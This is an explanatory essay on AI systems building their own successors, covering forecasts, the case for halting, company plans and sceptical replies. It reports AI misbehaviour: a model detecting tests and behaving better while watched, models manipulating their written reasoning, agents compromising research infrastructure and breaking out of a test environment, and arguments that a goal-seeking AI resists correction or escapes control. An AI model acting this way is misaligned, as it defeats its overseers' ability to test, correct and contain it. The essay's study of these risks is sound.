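Field and colleagues did not tally the dates their participants predicted, but one company researcher explained how to work one out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete about half the time. The researcher thought this time was doubling about every four months and would reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings, which would have meant roughly the spring of 2027. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, well ahead of that schedule, though this is a rough estimate with a likely range of about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites the 12-hour figure as a reason why Cotra's January forecasts already looked much too cautious.

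Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one of the most widely reported forecasts in May 2026. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his figure for 2027 as 30% and notes that his case rests mainly on benchmark trends. Clark said he reached his conclusion reluctantly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* nevertheless describes Anthropic's public warnings as partly a way to position itself as the responsible developer. Conitzer agrees that such claims deserve scepticism, but doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product could do.

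The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the group's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

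On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

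Their main reason was a new METR estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. Under their own model, an AI-driven speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, so they had to reconsider the model as well as the date. They tried several other methods, most of which produced a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

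Others were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that predicted dates should move closer, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) featured Kokotajlo alongside Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Even they agreed the prospect was serious enough to need a plan.

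| Forecaster | When in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May | AI able to build its successor with no human involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | August | Full automation of AI research | Around 2030 or 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
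| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | November | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, in the debate hosted by Patel | November | Intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in the same debate | November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The system Clark forecasts could build a successor without being better than the best human researchers, so it might well arrive before the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast.

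Past forecasts give some guide to whose predictions to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress in its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd suggests that anyone who expected company leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

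## The case for not letting AI build its successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most complete case against AI that builds its successors in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of superintelligence for two decades, and Soares is its president. They mainly claim that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, which makes the same case online, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

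Stuart Russell and Jacob Coxon are less certain of disaster but also want AI companies to hold back. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, and Coxon is a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

The book is about superintelligence, however people reach it. It is relevant to AI that builds its successors because using AI to improve AI could be the fastest route to superintelligence.

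### Five premises

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that the book has "premises that aren't fully explained". Combined with what others have argued about AI research in particular, the premises come to five:

1. People cannot yet verify what a capable model is aiming at. In MIRI's terms, developers "grow" models instead of designing them, and have no method for putting a particular aim into one or confirming that it is there.
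2. A model that builds the next one passes on its faults or makes them worse. MIRI calls plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI unsound.
3. Checking falls behind as the work grows faster and harder to follow. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects agents to produce research at speeds and volumes that "defeat human oversight".
4. The gap between what AI can do and what society can guard against widens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that self-improving AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", a line that the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) now quotes against his company.
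5. Some failures could not be undone. Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that humanity gets only one real try at artificial superintelligence (ASI).

### What a model is aiming at

Training raises the scores of a model's outputs but does not reveal what inside the model produces those outputs. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A model could likewise learn aims that match its developers' wishes during training but not once it has more options.

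Tests may miss this, because a model with bad aims has reason to behave well while people are watching and can still correct it. MIRI likens such tests to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them hold power in a board game. Lermen cites some direct evidence from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed those signs, misbehaviour rose modestly, so the tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was.

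In a 2020 passage that Conitzer quotes, Russell wrote that researchers were only beginning to understand the simplest decision-making systems, "let alone machines intelligent enough to design their own successors". Conitzer is not sure that researchers have got much further since.

### How faults could grow

A model with the wrong aims might deliberately build them into its successor. MIRI argues that a system pursuing a goal will resist any change to that goal, because the changed system would no longer pursue it. But if nobody knows how to give a model a chosen aim, a misaligned model may not be able to either. Its successor could end up with different wrong aims, which would be no better for people.

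Faults could also grow without any scheming. Lermen points out that progress in ability is easy to score. On one coding benchmark, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score, and researchers have not agreed on what alignment means. Agents told to improve both ability and alignment would probably improve ability faster, so each successor could be more capable than the last without being more trustworthy. This version of the premise is more plausible than the one that involves scheming, because it requires only that agents do best at work whose results they can measure. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models pass on their faults.

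Having AI do the alignment research too would not remove the difficulty. Conitzer calls fully automating that research a contradiction in terms, because people would still have to do one last piece of it, making the AI that does the rest, and they would have to get that right.

### More than anyone can read

Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents could produce about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time reviewers could check. If each agent produced 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, together they would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. The reviewers, reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would get through about 100 million words a day. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, the ratio will reach about a million in four years.

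The assumed speed is high, but even at a tenth of it the agents would write about a thousand times too much. Anthropic alone already runs more agents than the estimate assumes.

People don't need to read everything AI produces to oversee it, just as the head of a laboratory does not read every line of code the staff write. Lermen expects companies to have AI summarise the work and pass doubtful cases up to people. This would work only if the summariser were reliable, which people cannot yet verify either. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it helps, but it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Agents might also design successors that reason without words, to make them more efficient.

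### A gap that is hard to measure

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between ability and safeguards as a subtraction:

G = C(AI) − C(control)

C(AI) stands for what AI can do, and C(control) for the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. G is the gap between them, which widens whenever AI's abilities grow faster than control. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. A constant gap can also already be unsafe. Because neither quantity has an agreed unit, a widening gap is a good reason to develop safeguards quickly but cannot be used to determine when AI development should stop.

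### Failures that could not be undone

In November 1982, engineers on Earth sent new battery software to Viking 1, a NASA lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. Yudkowsky uses the case to show that the means of correcting errors can itself fail. Today a developer can deal with a bad model by going back to an earlier one, retraining it or pausing work. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system might be able to prevent all three.

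According to MIRI, Russell explains why people would lose such a contest by comparing the world to a larger chessboard. A chess program on a laptop already beats any human, and machines may one day make better moves than people in the world at large. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a new model starts with only the access that people give it. MIRI answers that people will give it plenty of access, because a superintelligence sealed off from the world would be useless to them.

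Yudkowsky adds that any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AI that can't. Critics who replied to the essay accepted that there will be a first critical try, but thought people could learn from weaker models beforehand and perhaps have those models do much of the safety work. They disagree with him about how much of that learning would carry over to the more dangerous AI, and the history of space probes cannot settle the question.

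Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on how far the process has gone. A developer can delete a slightly better successor that has never left the developer's machines. The danger of permanent failure is a reason not to build that successor only if later ones might follow too quickly or too quietly for anyone to stop them. MIRI expects this, and thinks the point of no return is too hard to predict for "wait and see" to be a safe policy.

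### Never, not yet, or not without approval

People who accept some or all of these premises reach three conclusions of different strength.

| Conclusion | Premises required | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Not without human approval | People cannot verify a model's aims (1), and some failures are permanent (5) | The people approving can judge the evidence and are able to refuse |
| Not yet | The same two, and either AI builders worsen faults (2) or people cannot keep up with the checking (3) | People can use the delay to make the process safe |
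| Never | People will never be able to verify a model's aims, and some failures are permanent | Nothing else. Someone could also reach this conclusion by holding that a handover would be wrong even if it were safe |

The widening gap (4) adds urgency to all three, but none of them depends on it.

MIRI, the institute behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants a worldwide halt only until superintelligence can be aligned, which it expects is possible in principle. MIRI thinks the research might take several generations, and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, partly because too few people can tell a good proposal from a fatal one. *Contra Collier on IABIED* describes the book's fallback for readers who accept only part of its argument, which is that governments should at least make sure now that they could pause AI development later.

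In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said companies must prove that superintelligence is safe and benefits people. By his standard, scientists have to be convinced and the public has to broadly accept the technology. He conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. If companies must prove safety, the inability to verify a model's aims is almost enough by itself to justify waiting.

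Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as careful. He was most concerned about self-improvement, which he expected to lead soon to systems that could "acquire real power and resources" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). He proposed a milder remedy than MIRI's, in which Anthropic and OpenAI would first agree on restrictions on self-improvement, and international agreements might follow (eWeek, *Anthropic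 Researcher Quits*).

Two colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing, though his forecast could still be wrong. Hubinger's and Marks's statements about alignment count for more, because they work on the problem and their employer would benefit if they could report that they had solved it.

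Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to saying that AI should never build its successors. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), he called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He has also said that most experts believe people would lose control of AI systems that build their own successors. That claim goes further than the survey evidence. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI.

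A permanent ban would need a reason that could still hold as alignment improves. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a scenario that might provide one, in which people stay alive and prosperous but delegate so much that they permanently lose all influence over the long-term future. Anyone who considers that a catastrophe in itself has grounds to oppose giving even a well-aligned AI the whole job of building its successors.

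### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection is that people already approve machine work they cannot fully understand. Programmers run the machine code compilers produce without reading it, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. AI development has gradually moved in the same direction. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. On this view, people can let AI build its successors and judge them by their results.

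Critics reply that people have other grounds for trusting compilers and drugs. A programmer can check a compiler's output against known answers, and a compiler doesn't detect tests and behave differently during them. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug. When a model builds its successor, much of the evidence that the successor is safe may come from the model itself. The successor may look better in tests than it is, and it may be impossible to withdraw after a bad enough mistake. A person would still sign the approval, but this would protect no one if nothing that person saw could have led them to refuse.

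Habit makes this worse. Lermen cites research on older kinds of automation in which people gradually stopped double-checking reliable systems. False alarms also make people complacent, and knowing that an alarm is real isn't enough to fix the model. Conitzer compared the approver to a bail judge deferring to a computer, and adds that the process could move too fast for people to follow even if the AI tried to help them.

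Human approval can be meaningful. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A developer could work towards this by giving reviewers evidence that did not come from the model building the successor, and by recording how often they say no. If they never do, the developer cannot tell from the approvals alone whether the work is excellent or the review is worthless.

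The further checking falls behind the work, the less human approval is worth. People who ask only for that approval, but accept that checking is falling behind, therefore have to want the work to slow down until reviewers can keep up, which in practice is close to saying that AI should not build its successors yet.

### Who would own the process

A separate worry arises if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. A company or government whose AI kept improving itself, with no rival close behind, could gain power that nobody else could check. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed feared such a lead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of an "extreme and hard-to-reverse" concentration of power. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It also argues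 that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins.

In November the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and several Nobel laureates signed a statement against Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and also signed, accused the company of telling prospective investors that self-improvement was its "competitive advantage". If he is right, the company's pitch supports the worry about power more than the worry about extinction, because investors profit from a lead only while the company controls its AI.

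The fear of losing control of AI and the fear of giving its owner too much power do not fit together easily. MIRI denies that whoever built a superintelligence would possess it in any useful sense. Progress in alignment would ease the first fear, but it would also give the owner a more dependable tool. The remedies conflict too, since MIRI wants advanced AI work confined to a few secure, monitored locations, while Forethought wants computing power and access spread widely. Requiring human approval would limit the owner's power only if the approval came from someone outside the company with the authority to refuse.

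## The case for going ahead, and what the companies are doing

Many of the people building AI that could design its successors share at least some of the critics' fears. They go ahead because they expect faster progress in science and medicine, hope that AI will help with alignment, and believe that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would take the lead.

### Faster science and medicine

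Anthropic expects that an AI system able to do AI research by itself would have skills that carry over to the rest of science. It might, for example, make clinical trials more productive. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Anthropic's Jack Clark called the prospect especially promising for science and medicine. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes in *An Alien Mind* that aligned AI will develop new therapies and bring broad material abundance.

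AI research is a natural place to start, because success there would speed up whatever the AI did next. Recursive, a start-up founded on this idea, plans to build AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, one of its founders, Tim Rocktäschel, borrows the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to take in. Training more human scientists would then be of limited help.

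If this is right, delay also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if a treatment had come sooner. Salib warns in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that needless restrictions could harm global welfare and block breakthroughs that would make AI safer.

How much harm a delay would do depends on how many of these benefits require AI to build its successors. Anthropic admits that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Existing models can also still contribute a lot. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than people could fix them. A short pause might therefore do fairly little harm to science and medicine, but one lasting several decades could do a great deal.

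### Help with alignment and defence

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. Pachocki supports this with two past examples. Training on people's ratings, a standard alignment method, was also key to making the first AI assistants. Developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in words. He also doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, people will soon understand how models apply their values in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, stopping work on making AI more capable would also slow work on alignment.

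The examples show that the two have advanced together, but not that alignment will keep up. Pachocki himself reports that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less reliable, because newer models are better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Conitzer has the impression that even the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

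Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical systems. Later, defenders may need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular because the proposed remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

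The argument for building AI as a defence against dangerous AI depends on what rivals would do. It is not circular if someone else will build dangerous AI regardless, because defenders will need something to match it. But if the most dangerous systems come from the same few companies that would build the defences, those companies could reduce the threat by all slowing down.

### Stopping alone

Anthropic says a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the same point in February, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors continued (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

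Conitzer examines this kind of reasoning with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, but each process started does expected damage *r* to both players. If the risks are additive, starting changes a player's result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. Each player gets 1 − 2*r* if both start and 0 if neither does.

| Expected damage from each process | What self-interest recommends | Result for each player |
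|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4 | Start | 1/2, better than if neither had started |
| *r* = 3/4 | Start | −1/2, worse than if neither had started |
| *r* = 3/2 | Hold back | 0 |

When *r* is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, so an agreement would help them both. When *r* is above 1, a player that starts loses more than it gains, even if its rival has already started.

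However, recursive self-improvement may end in disaster whoever starts it, so that two processes would be no more dangerous than one. In that case, with *r* at 3/2, a player whose rival has started loses 3/2 by holding back but only 1/2 by joining in. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is lighting candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Both would still be better off if neither lit any, and neither has a reason to start while the other refrains.

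Conitzer thinks this second game is closer to the companies' argument. It justifies joining a race already under way, but not starting one. The game also assumes that both players are equally dangerous, while the companies argue that a careful leader would make everyone safer. If so, a careful company has a stronger reason to stay in front. But every company that considers itself the careful one can reason this way, and they cannot all be right.

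*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and opposes a pause even if all developers join it. It calls for regulating dangerous applications of AI while improving the underlying technology as fast as possible. Such rules could miss harm a model does before release. Kahn reports that this summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

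### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. Its authors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describe three possible futures.

In the first, progress stalls. Good research judgment might not emerge from more data and compute, or chips and electricity might run short. Even then, the spread of today's AI through the economy would change a great deal. Anthropic includes this future for completeness but thinks it unlikely, because it has so far seen no sign of slowing in anything it can measure.

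In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government could use the same productivity to watch its whole population, and a propagandist could use it to tailor manipulation to each person. The slowest step, such as human review of code, would limit the speed of the whole process. Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards this future.

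In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves and the pace depends mainly on compute. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this case. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they found none. But the occasional misalignment in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people might be unable to build the tools to tell which was happening.

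The case for going ahead is stronger in the second future than in the third, because in the second people can still check the results and change course. But a company could intend to stay in the second and drift into the third by handing over one decision after another to AI.

### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target and was making strong progress towards the second, now set for March 2028.

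OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

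OpenAI's definition allows for this kind of help, so the company can reasonably say it met the target. But it also wrote the definition and measured the result. An automated intern that needs this much steering is well short of a researcher that can work alone. The 2028 target is much harder, because Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company believes it could make its models better at mathematical research, but has not prioritized this because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

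### Google, Meta and developers in Asia

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not yet significantly sped up its own progress. Its parent company, Alphabet, is also backing the idea through an investment in Recursive. The venture capital firm a16z says in *Investing in Mirendil* that most major AI laboratories have built platforms for automating research and use them internally. The firm has an interest in describing the market this way because Mirendil, the start-up it invested in, wants to sell such a platform, but its account is consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI report.

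Researchers at Meta published work in 2024 on "self-rewarding" models, which score their own answers during training. This automates only one step of building a model. In Japan, Sakana AI has opened a laboratory devoted to self-improving AI.

Much less is public about Elon Musk's xAI and the large Chinese developers. A team from the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory and elsewhere has proposed a benchmark, the Meta-Agent Challenge, to measure how well AI systems can improve themselves. The benchmark shows that researchers in China are studying self-improvement, but it reveals little about Chinese companies' plans.

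### Companies founded on the idea

Recursive launched in May 2026 with $650 million from investors, who valued it at $4.65 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026), Alphabet's GV fund and the firm Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, was formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) noted that the company had fewer than 30 employees and no product. In July it signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud, committing nearly two-thirds of the amount it had raised.

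Socher said in *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (Amazon, 2026) that the system could already "outperform years of human optimization". In October, Recursive released its first product, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive's own AI did much of the work of building it, according to *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026). Flint is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of making a small model, but recursive self-improvement would require the system to build something better at AI research than itself. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that AI had improved small parts of its own software, but that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune of Recursive told the magazine that the field was where image generation had been a decade earlier, shortly before its pictures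 became startlingly realistic.

The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence wants AI to design better chips, which would then run better AI. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, helped create AlphaChip, which Google uses to speed up chip design. In January 2026, less than two months after launching, the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026).

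Mirendil wants to give outsiders the kind of automated research that frontier developers keep for themselves. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta founded it after leaving Anthropic in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) reports that Mehta had helped start Anthropic's own effort to automate parts of its research. In June 2026, Mirendil announced $200 million in funding at a valuation of $1 billion. The Next Web (2026) called the sum striking for a company with no product.

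Discovery Loop has the best-known founders, including Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain and co-directed Google's Gemini models. Its investor Radical Ventures writes in *Our investment in Discovery Loop* that the company aims to run thousands of experiments in parallel, with AI proposing each hypothesis, testing it and analysing the results without human intervention.

The funding rounds for Recursive, Ricursive and Mirendil total $1.15 billion, and Nvidia invested in all three. This shows serious investors think the idea might work, though Nvidia also gains from anything that increases demand for its chips.

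### Caution beside conduct

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Four months earlier, it had dropped a promise to train new AI systems only if it could guarantee beforehand that it had adequate safeguards. The new policy commits it to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. The two positions are consistent, because Anthropic has argued throughout that stopping alone achieves little. But the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until its competitors accept it, and Nolan thought they were unlikely to.

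Anthropic has also limited what other people can do with its models. When it released Claude Fable 5, it said it would make the model less effective at some AI research without telling the user, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the secrecy and called the justification, recursive self-improvement, "pretty science-fiction". The restriction might keep a dangerous ability away from careless developers, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, so it is hard to tell from the restriction which matters more to the company.

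OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full, aligned recursive self-improvement, but it is keeping its 2028 target. Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common.

OpenAI has accepted some delay. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one important kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction may well have made work on the riskiest model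 safer, but it barely reduced total training, so restricting one model is a poor way to slow a company's research overall.

Recursive has been more confident. Its website promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". At a conference in December, Socher dismissed the warnings as elaborate science fiction "sometimes now disguised as research" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*).

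### Are the warnings marketing?

Anthropic published its June essay days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the company's call was genuine and that he believed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go "full speed ahead". The article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, also quotes a post by Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech about a "hype train" of big AI companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using talk of safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies.

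The charge returned in November, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) pointed out that the company had commissioned an outside assessment of its progress and then redacted the evidence the assessors found most useful. Anthropic said the details might help competitors. That may be true, but the redaction leaves outsiders unable to check a claim that could affect the share price.

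Conitzer, however, doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product could do. Many of the employees who raise the alarm seem sincere to him, and he points out that several hacking incidents have made the risk to cybersecurity undeniable.

His reply is more convincing for warnings about hacking than for warnings about self-improvement. A company that says its AI may soon build a better AI is describing a danger, but investors can also hear a promise that its lead will keep growing. Socher made that promise outright when he announced the Amazon deal, saying that Recursive's advantage "will compound". The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

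A self-interested motive would not make the warning false either. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders", that nobody can work out whether AI is dangerous by debating what executives are scheming. Conitzer looked for evidence that did not depend on the companies' word. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, without telling it how. It built a small one, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many kinds, apparently with some success. The result was far weaker than the AI that made it, which Conitzer attributes largely to an ordinary user's limited computing power.

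## The case that the worry is overdrawn

Most prominent sceptics accept that AI now helps to build AI. They doubt that this will set off an intelligence explosion, or that an AI system good at research would gain power over the world. Some think the subject takes attention away from harm AI is already doing.

### Three claims about AI in research

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* denies that there is a single one: people are combining many specialised tools, each of which automates part of the research. When someone says that AI is improving itself, they may be making any of three claims:

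- **AI helps with research.** It writes code, for example, or runs experiments.
- **The help feeds back.** Better AI arrives sooner because of it, and then helps more.
- **The process sustains itself.** Each round of improvement is enough to bring about another at least as large.

The first claim is true, but it doesn't prove the second, because the work AI has taken over may not be what was holding research back. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares AI research with ordinary software companies. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. A year earlier, many people had expected output to grow enormously once AI wrote that much of the code. Writing code was perhaps a third of an engineer's job, which also includes deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining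 it and taking responsibility for it.

Some evidence supports the second claim. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. But a single speed-up doesn't prove the third claim, since each new model might add less help than the one before.

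The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates, largely from evidence of diminishing returns, that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but unlikely to cause a sudden take-off. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), calls it "a strong assumption" that growth could keep accelerating, because something in a finite world normally slows it down. The paper adds that nobody knows when such a slowdown would affect automated AI research.

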